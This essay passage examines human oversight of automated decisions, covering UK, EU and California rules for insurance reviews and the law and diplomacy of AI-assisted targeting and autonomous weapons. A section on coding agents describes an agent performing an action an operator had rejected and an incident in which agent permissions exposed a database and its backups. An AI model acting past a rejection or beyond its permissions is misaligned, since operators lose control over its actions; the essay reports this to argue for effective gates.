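The reviewer has to meet these criteria for every decision. Spot checks aren't enough, since the unchecked decisions have had no human involvement. The review must also come before the organisation applies the decision, and the organisation should record what the reviewer did. An insurer, for example, could log which documents the doctor opened and for how long, along with her reasons.

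The ICO says that designing a system doesn't count as involvement, because designers work long before anyone decides about a particular person. An insurer therefore couldn't pass this test by relying on a tool's design, however well the tool tracked the relevant human reasons.

Failing the test now has milder consequences. Erskine-Fox describes a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". An organisation whose reviewers are a formality can now often stop using them and automate the decision openly, provided that it tells people about the decision, hears their objections, and lets them contest it and ask for a human to review it. ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* calls this later review "intervention", to distinguish it from "involvement" while the decision is being made. The later review must also be more than a token gesture.

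Openly automating decisions is better than having someone sign two hundred of them unread, because people at least know that software decided. But a review that starts after the decision may come too late for a patient who has already been sent home. Britain has stricter rules for health data. A solely automated decision can use it only if the person explicitly consents, or if there is a substantial public interest and the decision is either necessary for a contract or authorised by law. An insurer therefore couldn't simply dismiss its doctors and let a discharge tool decide alone.

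It is too early to say whether the British test works. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) cites evidence that organisations apply meaningful involvement inconsistently. In *AI and recruitment*, the law firm Edwin Coe expected final guidance before the end of 2026, followed by a statutory code of practice.

### What Europe will require from late 2027

The EU's AI Act divides oversight duties between the companies that make high-risk AI systems and the organisations that use them. Under the European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 14*, makers must design a system so that its overseers can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it safely. The design must also help overseers stay aware of automation bias. Under *Article 26*, the organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the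 support they need. It must also keep the system's logs for at least six months and tell people when it uses a high-risk system to help make decisions about them.

Neither list mentions time for review. A regulator could argue that "necessary support" includes enough time to read a file, but Article 26 also preserves the organisation's freedom to arrange its own resources. The duty on automation bias is also weak. In the European hiring experiment, warning professionals that an AI might lead them to discriminate didn't make them less likely to follow it.

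The Act is more specific about systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. However, EU or national law can exempt the police and border authorities on the grounds that this requirement is disproportionate. The exemption could cover police work like that in the Robert Williams case, where officers arrested him based on a false match.

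These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, mainly because the technical standards were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Under the same regulation, instead of ensuring that staff understand AI, organisations now only have to take measures to support that understanding.

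To show compliance, an organisation could produce training records, job descriptions and logs of overrides. These would show that reviewers were qualified and could disagree, but not that they caught any errors. The Act also may not cover the hospital case. Its list includes software that prices health insurance or assesses applicants' risk, and software that public authorities use to decide who gets healthcare benefits, but it doesn't clearly include a private insurer's tool for ending cover.

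### California's rule for insurers

California's Senate Bill 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, took effect in January 2025. Insurers had denied about a quarter of health claims in the state the year before, according to West Hawaii Today's *New California law prohibits using AI as basis to deny health insurance* (2025). The law forbids software to deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity (AGORA, *California SB 1120*, 2024). Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may decide what is medically necessary. That person must review and consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances.

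Several of the law's provisions are relevant to disputes in the earlier cases. The law bars a tool from basing its determination solely on data about a group, which is a problem for any insurer that relies only on a discharge date drawn from a database of past patients. It covers any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool", so arguing that PxDx isn't an algorithm wouldn't help Cigna under this law. It also covers reviews after treatment, which is when Cigna said its reviews took place.

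The bill added these software rules to an older law about how insurers review care, and the older parts may protect patients more. An insurer cannot end ongoing care until it has notified the treating doctor and that doctor has agreed to a care plan that suits the patient's needs. A denial must give clear clinical reasons, and the notice to the treating doctor must include the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible. The state can inspect the tool and fine the insurer for each violation.

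A signature doesn't prove that a doctor reviewed and considered the patient's file. An inspector would want to see the file's access log, the time spent on it, and reasons that mention something specific to the patient. A doctor who spent 1.2 seconds on a claim plainly did not consider the patient's history. But the law sets no minimum time or maximum caseload, so a two-minute review would be harder to challenge.

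The patients in the Minnesota lawsuit would probably gain little from a law like this. They had Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run for the federal government, and federal law overrides most state rules on such plans.

### Measures for the people who do the reviewing

These laws mostly describe the qualities a reviewer should have and leave working conditions to the employer. Researchers, regulators and critics of weak oversight have suggested more practical measures, each aimed at a particular way review fails.

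| Measure | Failure it addresses | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Enough time, with a cap on cases | Reviewers sign files they haven't read | Only recommended |
| Information that the AI didn't use | Reviewers repeat the AI's judgment or follow their own preferences | Supported by records from Allegheny County's child-abuse screening, but not by a trial |
| Authority to overrule without penalty | Staff agree with the AI to protect their jobs | Only recommended |
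| Training, and regular practice without the AI | Reviewers don't know where the AI fails, or lose the skill to notice | A written warning failed in the hiring experiment; regular practice is only recommended |
| A judgment recorded before the AI's appears | The AI's answer shapes what the reviewer looks for | Tested in the laboratory |
| Planted errors | Nobody knows how many errors reviewers catch | In use at airports; only recommended for AI review |
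| Published override and reversal rates | Outsiders can't tell real review from a formality | Only recommended |
| A named decision-maker | Nobody can be asked to explain the decision | Required in California; effect on decisions untested |
| Appeal to a different person | Reviewers defend their own mistakes | Appeals do reverse denials, but few patients appeal |

Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) says the British regulator recommended that organisations train reviewers to be sceptical, tell them how often the system could be wrong, and assure them that they won't suffer for overriding it. That assurance does little if the reviewer also has a speed target. At Cigna, Debby Day could find errors only by working more slowly than her bosses wanted, so they didn't need to forbid her to disagree with anyone. A rule against penalising overrides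 therefore also has to prevent penalties for the time they take.

The approach with the best experimental support is to make people think before they see the machine's answer. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace an ingredient to reduce the carbohydrates, with suggestions from a simulated AI. Some participants had to either answer first, wait for the AI's suggestion or ask for it. As a group, they followed wrong suggestions less often than people who saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. They also liked these designs less, which may explain why few companies would choose them. Replacing ingredients is very different from deciding when a patient can go home, so hospitals and insurers would need to repeat the test with their own staff.

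The laws leave out the share of mistakes a reviewer catches, but planting errors is a way to measure it. Airports already do something similar with software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage and records whether the screener notices them.

An insurer that did the same would need a large sample. If a doctor catches 20 of 50 planted errors, her true detection rate could be from about 27% to 54%. With 160 out of 400, the range narrows to about 35% to 45%, so the insurer would have to pool results from many doctors. It would also need independent rechecks to find out how often doctors wrongly overturn correct recommendations.

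Publishing override rates alone could do harm. If a regulator treated a low rate as proof of rubber-stamping, insurers could raise it by telling doctors to disagree more often. A high rate doesn't prove that review works either, since the recruiters in the hiring experiment often overrode the AI without correcting its errors. Override rates are more useful when published with the share of planted errors that reviewers catch and the share of denials reversed on appeal.

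An appeal should go to someone outside the organisation that made the decision. For example, a second Cigna doctor rejected Nick van Terheyden's appeal, and he won only when an independent reviewer considered it. Because so few patients appeal, even a good appeal system can't replace the first review.

### Responsibility should follow control

Even a better review process can fail, so there must be a fair way to assign responsibility when it does. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues offer a starting point with their rule that a person's responsibility shouldn't exceed their authority or ability. In their example, a manager who signs off on an AI's hiring recommendations without taking any real part in the assessment has the final say but little control.

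A doctor given 200 forms to sign in a four-hour afternoon has 72 seconds for each. If an error takes 20 minutes to find, whoever set that workload is mainly responsible when she misses it. She keeps some responsibility, because she could have refused to sign or stated that she hadn't read the file. Her share depends on how much refusing would have harmed her.

The public won't necessarily divide the blame this way. *In the loop, out of sync* reports two experiments in which 780 people read about a hospital patient who died after an AI system wrongly gave them low priority. Participants held the nurse about equally responsible whether she had to authorise the system's decisions or only supervised it. When the system was poorly designed for human control, they held the hospital's board and IT staff more responsible but held the nurse no less responsible. The participants were judging short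 invented stories, but the results suggest that better evidence about managers won't by itself protect the operator.

Naming the decision-maker therefore calls for caution. California's rule lets a treating doctor telephone the reviewer who refused the care and ask for an explanation. It could also turn the reviewer into a moral crumple zone if the insurer had allowed no time to read the file. The denial notice could reduce this danger by also naming the executive who approved the tool and the caseload.

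The principle is harder to apply to people who supervise AI agents, because the agent may act before anyone reads its plan. Stephanie Jarmak, in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), recommends assigning responsibility only where control exists, and distinguishes an advisory review from an effective gate. An operator can record a rejection in an advisory review, but the agent can still carry out the action unless a gate blocks it. A company can test which it has by having an operator reject a harmless action and checking whether the agent still performs it.

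Jarmak also proposes extending an agent's authority gradually, one class of action at a time. A good record at editing documents isn't evidence that an agent can safely delete a database, and some actions should always need approval. She discusses an incident in which a database and its recovery data were exposed to the same failure. Telling an agent to be careful doesn't limit the damage its permissions allow it to do.

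On this view, an operator who approves a deletion is responsible if she could see what the agent would delete, had time to check, and could have stopped it. If she saw only a vague summary among hundreds of requests, the manager who granted the permission bears more of the responsibility. If she rejected the deletion and it went ahead anyway, she is not responsible. Jarmak bases her advice on a broad review of research and engineering practice, and acknowledges that the strength of the evidence varies by topic.

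### Day 17 again

Suppose the insurer adopted all of these measures. The tool still predicts that the woman with the broken hip will be ready to leave on day 17, but its prediction now only starts a review. A doctor who has 12 files to review that afternoon, instead of 200, opens hers. He reads the treating doctor's recommendation and a physiotherapist's note that she can't yet climb stairs and that her bedroom is upstairs. He records his own estimate, day 24, and the screen shows him the tool's date only after he has done so.

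The reviewer may still decide that day 17 is right, perhaps because the woman's family can put a bed downstairs. In that case he calls the treating doctor, and the insurer keeps paying until the two agree on a plan. The notice explains the decision and gives his name and number. If the family appeals, a doctor who doesn't work for the insurer decides the appeal before she leaves.

She could still fall, since careful doctors make mistakes and people fall in hospitals too. But the insurer would have had to consider the stairs before it stopped paying. If something went wrong, the file would show what the doctor knew, what he decided before seeing the tool's date, and how much time his employer had given him.

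### What it costs

At 20 minutes per file, reviewing 10,000 recommendations takes about 3,300 hours, or roughly a year's work for two full-time doctors. If a doctor costs the insurer $150 an hour, the reviews cost $500,000, or $50 per patient.

The value of this spending depends on how good the reviews are. The reviewer in the earlier example turned the tool's 500 errors into 585. Suppose the new measures let her catch 70% of the errors and wrongly overturn only 1% of the correct recommendations. Then 150 of the original errors would remain and wrong reversals would add 95, making 245 in total. The insurer would avoid 255 of the wrong decisions it would make using the tool alone, at just under $2,000 each. That seems low compared with the cost of a second broken hip, but nobody has shown that the measures would improve reviewers this much.

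The cheaper option is to review only the recommendations that the tool flags as doubtful, which reduced errors even with the weaker reviewer. The law limits this option, because California requires a clinician for every denial and the British guidance would count the unflagged cases as solely automated. Unless the reviewers are good, a rule that guarantees everyone a human review can therefore produce more errors than one that concentrates the reviewers' time on doubtful cases. But guaranteed review gives every patient a person who can explain the decision, which may be worth some loss of accuracy.

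If care continues during a review, the insurer pays for the delay, though another patient may be waiting for the bed. If treatment hasn't started, the patient bears the delay herself. California limits that delay to five business days, or 72 hours when her health is in serious danger. ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026) acknowledges that automated decisions can be faster and more consistent. An insurer could keep much of that speed by letting software approve care immediately and sending only possible refusals to a doctor. California bans software from deciding to deny, delay or modify care. The ban doesn't mention approvals, although another sentence in the law reserves determinations of medical necessity for clinicians.

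An insurer could test the most expensive measure, the cap on cases, without waiting for a new law. It could introduce the cap in half of its review offices, chosen at random, and plant the same errors in the cases at every office. If the doctors with more time caught no more errors than the others, the money would be better spent giving doctors information that the tool lacks.

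## Human control over the use of force

Nobody can reverse an air strike, so the law of war relies on checks before an attack and on punishment and compensation after it. It places these duties on the person who attacks, the commander and the state, and it was written for wars in which people chose the targets.

### The attacker, the commander and the state

A soldier who intentionally attacks civilians commits a war crime. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, the prosecutor generally has to prove that the soldier meant to cause the result or knew it would follow in the ordinary course of events. Suppose an officer releases a drone that selects its own targets, knowing that about one in twenty of them turns out to be a civilian. He doesn't want to hit civilians and doesn't expect to on any single flight, so he is reckless at most. Judges at the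 International Criminal Court have read the statute as generally excluding recklessness, while the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted it as enough to convict someone of attacking civilians, so the officer's guilt could depend on which court tried him.

A prosecutor might have a stronger case by charging him over the whole campaign. If he releases a hundred such drones and each attacks one target with a 5% chance of hitting a civilian, the chance that at least one hits a civilian is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or more than 99%. He then knows that a civilian will almost certainly be hit, though not by which drone. It is unsettled whether such statistical knowledge meets the knowledge requirement for a crime.

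A commander is criminally responsible for his troops' crimes if he knew or should have known about them and didn't take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent them or have the culprits prosecuted. This rule applies only when a subordinate has committed a crime, which a weapon can't do. Schieman's comparison between an autonomous weapon and a dangerous soldier may be morally sound, but a prosecutor would have to charge the commander as the weapon's user, and so would again have to prove intent.

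Even commanders of human troops can escape conviction for crimes those troops commit. In 2018, appeal judges at the International Criminal Court acquitted Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese leader whose soldiers had murdered and raped civilians in the Central African Republic. They held that the trial judges had paid too little attention to the limits on what he could do from another country. An officer whose drone has lost its radio link could make a similar argument, unless courts must also consider why he released a drone he couldn't call back.

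Autonomous weapons pose less of a problem for state responsibility. A state that violates the law of war owes reparation, and it is responsible for what its armed forces do even if no soldier is guilty of a crime. But victims must show that the state broke the law, and a reasonable mistake may not count as a violation. State immunity also usually prevents foreign courts from hearing their claims. In 1988, the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner that its crew had mistaken for a fighter, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis system had correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing, but the crew believed it was descending towards them. The United States paid the victims' families $61.8 million under a 1996 settlement and never admitted legal liability.

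The legal scholar León Castellanos-Jankiewicz wants rules for attacks that nobody controls or observes. Asser Institute's *[Op-ed] “AI Is killing autonomously. Time for new rules* (2026) summarises his argument, which starts from a swarm of ten drones that killed at least two combatants near Bakhmut, in Ukraine. The drones' maker said that AI identified the targets, and that "everything will be dead" in the area where his side launches them. Castellanos-Jankiewicz proposes enforceable duties for states that deploy unpredictable weapons and liability for the companies that develop them. The duties for states are more promising, because states choose where to use a weapon. American law already protects many military contractors from lawsuits if they built what the government specified, so company liability would need new legislation as well as a treaty.

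### What the Red Cross would forbid

At the UN talks in Geneva, the representative of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) said that the law of war requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a particular attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly (transcript in United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026). The ICRC doesn't ask for a person to approve every shot.

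The ICRC would therefore forbid autonomous weapons that target people, as well as any whose effects users can't anticipate and limit. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which an autonomous weapon that targets people would not pose a significant risk to civilians or to soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It adds that police forces might adopt these weapons, although human rights law lets them use force only as a last resort.

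The ICRC would allow other autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles and warships. A civilian bus becomes a lawful target while it carries troops, but unlike a tank, it may be back in civilian use by the time the weapon finds it. The ICRC also wants limits on where, for how long and on what scale these weapons operate.

A critic could object that the ICRC's distinction protects a soldier on foot but not the same soldier inside a tank. The distinction makes sense as a rule about recognition, because a sensor can identify a tank more reliably than it can tell whether a person is fighting, wounded or surrendering. It would be less convincing if machines became better than soldiers at recognising surrender. Heyns's objection based on dignity would still apply, but the ICRC would need to rely on it more openly.

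### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

Defense Department Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and last revised in 2023, sets the American standard. It requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The government says "appropriate" is deliberately flexible. Commanders can exercise judgment without manual control, by deciding when, where and why to use a weapon that then selects its own targets.

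The directive therefore does not ban any type of weapon. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before forces receive them, though the deputy secretary of defense can waive this review when there is an urgent military need. Weapons that attack only targets a person has selected generally do not need this review.

Some of the directive's engineering rules are much easier to test than its standard of "appropriate" judgment, which hardly anyone could prove a commander had failed to meet. A weapon must finish its attack within the time and area that its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or prompt the operator for further instructions. Testers can move targets outside the permitted area and see whether the weapon follows them. The directive also requires new testing if software changes, including those made through machine learning,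 alter how the weapon operates.

These rules may not last. In June 2026 President Trump ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, and the government had published nothing by late September, according to InternetUA's *Росія і США спільно саботують конвенцію щодо військового ШІ* (2026), which relays a *Washington Post* report. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* for updating the directive's definitions rather than replacing them. Congress requires the Pentagon to notify it of any change within 30 days, but a president can still weaken the policy without Congress's consent.

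### The wording in Geneva

On 4 September 2026, a UN expert group working under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers, agreed on elements of a possible international instrument. The agreed text defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

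Aurel Sari argues in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that the word "combination" is ambiguous. Earlier drafts required the parts to be functionally integrated, which would include a missile's launcher but not a weather station that merely sends useful data. The final text requires only that they operate together. In a network, one sensor may find a target, another may confirm it, and any of several weapons may attack. The parts can change from one attack to the next, so a state may not know in advance which equipment it has to review as part of a weapon.

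The harder dispute was over control. Ireland had suggested that people should remain able to act on their judgment throughout a weapon's operation. Singapore replied that this was impossible for air defence, where a threat may be seconds away. Israel preferred "control and human judgment" to the older "human judgment and control", which it thought suggested continuous supervision. Canada didn't regard the proposed control measures as obligations that must all be met, whereas Bangladesh wanted clear duties and the ICRC said that every measure was necessary, according to the United Nations transcript.

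Singapore is right about incoming missiles, but a crew can still set limits in advance, as Horowitz and Scharre noted of existing defences. The ICRC pointed out that the draft set no maximum area or duration, and that two of its measures required only that users be able to impose limits. An air defence crew could satisfy those measures without approving each shot.

On the final day, American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the text behind closed doors, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which also relays reporting from the *Washington Post*. They removed requirements to ensure that weapons operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" manner, to consider ethics, and to have people review military targets identified by AI before an attack. Shortly before the session opened, the ICRC had called the predictability requirement essential. In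 *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch still considered the remaining text a sufficient foundation for negotiating a treaty.

| | ICRC proposal | Directive 3000.09 (2023) | UN experts' text (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeting people | Forbidden | Allowed, usually after senior review | No specific ban |
| Targeting objects | Only those military by nature | Any lawful target | Any lawful target |
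| Predictability | Users must be able to anticipate and limit the effects | Realistic tests before use | The words "predictable" and "reliable" removed |
| Legal force | Proposal for a treaty | American policy, under revision | Basis for further talks |

### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The 128 member states of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) met in Geneva from 16 November to decide whether to start negotiating a treaty on AI weapons. The committee chair proposed 15 days of negotiations in each of the next two years, leading to a draft protocol by 2028 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The convention works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision, and Russia held up the agenda on the first day.

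Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the mandate shrank over the last night. Supporters of a treaty first gave up the word "protocol" and settled for an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning, they offered to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the text no longer mentioned prohibitions.

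The expert group will draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide only afterwards whether it becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. Jurist reports that the United States favoured voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing law already governs these weapons. The campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Because the count includes states that were only open to negotiating, it shows a large majority for talks but not for a ban or any other particular rule.

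The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the mandate a significant step forward (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). It is the first mandate to draft an instrument in more than ten years of talks. But either the United States or Russia can still refuse a binding text in 2028, and neither has made any concessions yet.

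Russia has a point about existing law, which already forbids indiscriminate attacks and therefore any use of a weapon that can't distinguish soldiers from civilians. But a treaty could settle two questions that existing law leaves open: how large an area an autonomous weapon may search and for how long, and whether an officer who uses one recklessly is guilty of a crime.

Løvold thinks that states serious about such rules must now pursue them elsewhere. Governments did this when they agreed to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, outside the convention and without the United States or Russia. A similar treaty could stop member states from buying autonomous weapons and their companies from selling them. But it may restrain members less when they feel threatened. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the landmine treaty after Russia's full-scale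 invasion of Ukraine.

### Twenty seconds per target

An army can use AI to decide whom to kill without owning an autonomous weapon. In April 2024, *+972 Magazine* and the Hebrew site *Local Call* published an investigation by Yuval Abraham, who had spoken to six Israeli intelligence officers. The officers described Lavender, a system that scored Gaza's residents on how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. They said that early in the war it had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants.

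According to the officers, the army approved widespread use after checking a sample of several hundred and finding the system about 90% accurate. They said that reviewers often spent only about 20 seconds on a target before authorising an attack, mainly checking that the target was a man. One officer said that he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said that analysts must examine each target independently. The military and the officers agree that the database exists, but the review times and the accuracy figure come only from the officers, who are anonymous. No outside investigator has had access to the system's records.

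If the officers are right and the error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were on it by mistake. Checking whether a target was male would have caught very few of these mistakes. Reviewing the list would take about 206 hours at 20 seconds per person and about 6,200 hours at ten minutes per person, or roughly eight working weeks for 20 analysts. An army that can plan thousands of strikes could probably assign 20 analysts to the review, but during a war it may decide that it can't wait eight weeks.

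The law of war requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target and to presume that someone is a civilian when in doubt. A one-in-ten chance of error arguably leaves doubt that a 20-second review can't resolve. But better review would have fixed only part of what the officers described. They also said that in the war's first weeks, the army permitted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. People set that number, and a reviewer who correctly confirmed a target would still have allowed the strike on the target's family home.

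Lavender falls outside the rules on autonomous weapons because people approve and carry out the strikes. The American and Russian diplomats removed the clause that would have applied most directly, which required human review of AI-identified targets. Even that clause would have needed to specify what a review involves, since the Israeli officers did, in a sense, review each target.

### The school in Minab

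On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, a missile struck a girls' primary school in Minab, in the south of the country. Iranian officials said that more than 160 people died, most of them children. In March, the *New York Times* reported the preliminary findings of an American military inquiry, which held American forces responsible. The forces had been attacking a neighbouring Revolutionary Guards naval base that had once included the school building, and officers had apparently prepared the coordinates from outdated intelligence.

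AI's part in the strike is much less certain. American forces used Anthropic's chatbot to identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, according to a *Washington Post* report cited by InternetUA. The strike on the school happened during those hours, but that doesn't establish that AI proposed the school as a target or failed to detect the outdated record. Officials who described the inquiry thought human error was a more likely cause than a failure of new technology.

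Critics allege more broadly that AI lets armies produce targets faster than people can check them. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control. Approval could have failed to ensure control at Minab even if no software chose the school, because officers with a thousand targets to approve have less time to question an old entry. To find out, investigators would need to know who or what put the building on the target list, when someone last checked its use, and how long the approving officer spent on it.

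More time alone might not have helped, because an officer who reads the same outdated record for an hour will probably still approve it. The screeners in Allegheny County caught wrong scores because they had information that the software lacked. A recent satellite image could have provided such information here.

If the preliminary findings are right, nobody intended to hit a school, so a war crimes conviction is unlikely. Without a crime by a subordinate, command responsibility doesn't apply either. The law also requires an attacker to do everything feasible to verify a target. If a routine check would have revealed the school, the United States probably broke that rule and owes reparation to the families, whether or not AI was involved.

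### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The day before the strike, the American government had broken with Anthropic, whose model Claude its forces were using. Anthropic allowed the military to use Claude except for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon demanded permission for all lawful uses. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused, saying that current AI models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. He didn't rule out such weapons permanently, and he offered to help with research to make them more reliable.

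On 27 February, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, allowing up to six months to phase them out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label normally associated with foreign adversaries. Anthropic sued. In March, a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while the case continued. Meanwhile, OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon and said the agreement included human responsibility for the use of force.

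The Pentagon's best argument was that a private company shouldn't decide how an elected government fights. Voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's board, and a commander can't risk a supplier withdrawing software during an operation. The Pentagon also said that its policy already restricted autonomous weapons. Anthropic could answer that a supplier knows where its product fails and needn't sell it for those uses. The policy was also a weak guarantee, as Trump showed four months later by ordering its revision.

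But Anthropic's exception for fully autonomous weapons wouldn't have prevented a system like the one the Israeli officers described. It would have allowed Claude to suggest a thousand targets if officers approved them, however little time they had. A supplier worried about unreliable software could also set conditions on this use, such as a minimum amount of independent evidence for each target. It would then have to check whether the military met them, which is difficult when the records are secret.

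### Nuclear launch

Governments find it easier to promise human control over nuclear weapons. In 2022, the United States, Britain and France committed to keeping human control over, and involvement in, all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should control the decision to use them. Russia joined neither statement. Both are political commitments, and neither provides for inspections.

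The standard example used to argue for human control over the use of force is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty on 26 September 1983 when a satellite system indicated that five American missiles were on their way. He reported the warning as a false alarm because he reasoned that a real attack would involve far more missiles, he distrusted the new system, and ground radar had not confirmed the launch. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the warning.

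Petrov could overrule the machine because he had a second source of information and a reason to doubt the first. A president who has ten minutes to decide, and who sees only an assessment that AI has assembled from every sensor, may have neither, even though only she can order a launch. The word "informing" in the three countries' pledge is therefore as important as "executing". To honour the pledge, they would have to keep at least one source of warning that people can check without the AI.

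### What inspectors would need to see

Inspectors can count missiles and measure warheads, but they can't easily tell whether a drone waits for human approval before it attacks, because that may depend on a software setting that the army can change after the inspection. Inspecting weapons in a warehouse would therefore reveal little about human control, and inspectors would need records of particular attacks.

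Armies won't publish those records while they are fighting. In 2013, Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, two physicists who work on arms control, suggested a way to keep the records secret but let inspectors check them later. A console would record what the operator saw, what she ordered and when. The army would run the record through a hash function, a calculation that turns any file into a short code, and promptly give only the code to an international body. If someone later questioned the attack, the army would hand over the record and inspectors would recalculate the code. If anyone had altered the record, the two codes wouldn't match.

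The codes can't show that the army recorded every attack or that the original record was true, and a government might refuse to open its files. A treaty could presume a violation when a state withholds the evidence, following a similar rule in Europe's product liability directive. It would also need investigators who can compare the records with wreckage, satellite images and witnesses' accounts.

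The treaty would then need rules specific enough for a record to show when someone broke them. A breach of "meaningful" control or "appropriate" judgment would be hard to show. For weapons that select their own targets, the record could state the permitted types of target, the area, the maximum duration and the number of attacks, and investigators could compare these limits with what the weapon did. Missile defences could meet such a rule because it wouldn't require approval for each shot. In its *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026), Human Rights Watch also asked for effects that are traceable and explainable to the people responsible. Otherwise, a commander might have a complete record of an attack and still not know why the weapon chose its target.

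The rule should also cover software that recommends targets to people, or it would miss Lavender and whatever AI did in Iran. For each recommended target, the record could show the evidence that didn't come from the AI, when someone last verified it, how long the review took, and the names of the officer who approved the attack and the one who set the pace of reviews. A commander who demanded 20-second reviews would then be on record along with the analyst who carried them out.

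Even a complete record of a review can't show whether the reviewers would notice a mistake. Armies could test this in exercises by adding false targets, such as a former barracks that is now a school, and counting how many the reviewers reject. The test needs to be large, because a team that rejects all 100 false targets could still approve about 3% of such targets in the long run.

A country can begin strengthening human control over the use of force without a treaty. The U.S. Congress already requires annual reports through 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons that the Pentagon approves and deploys, and it has asked to be notified of every waiver of senior review. It could extend the reports to targeting software and require them to include review times and test results, in a classified annex if necessary.
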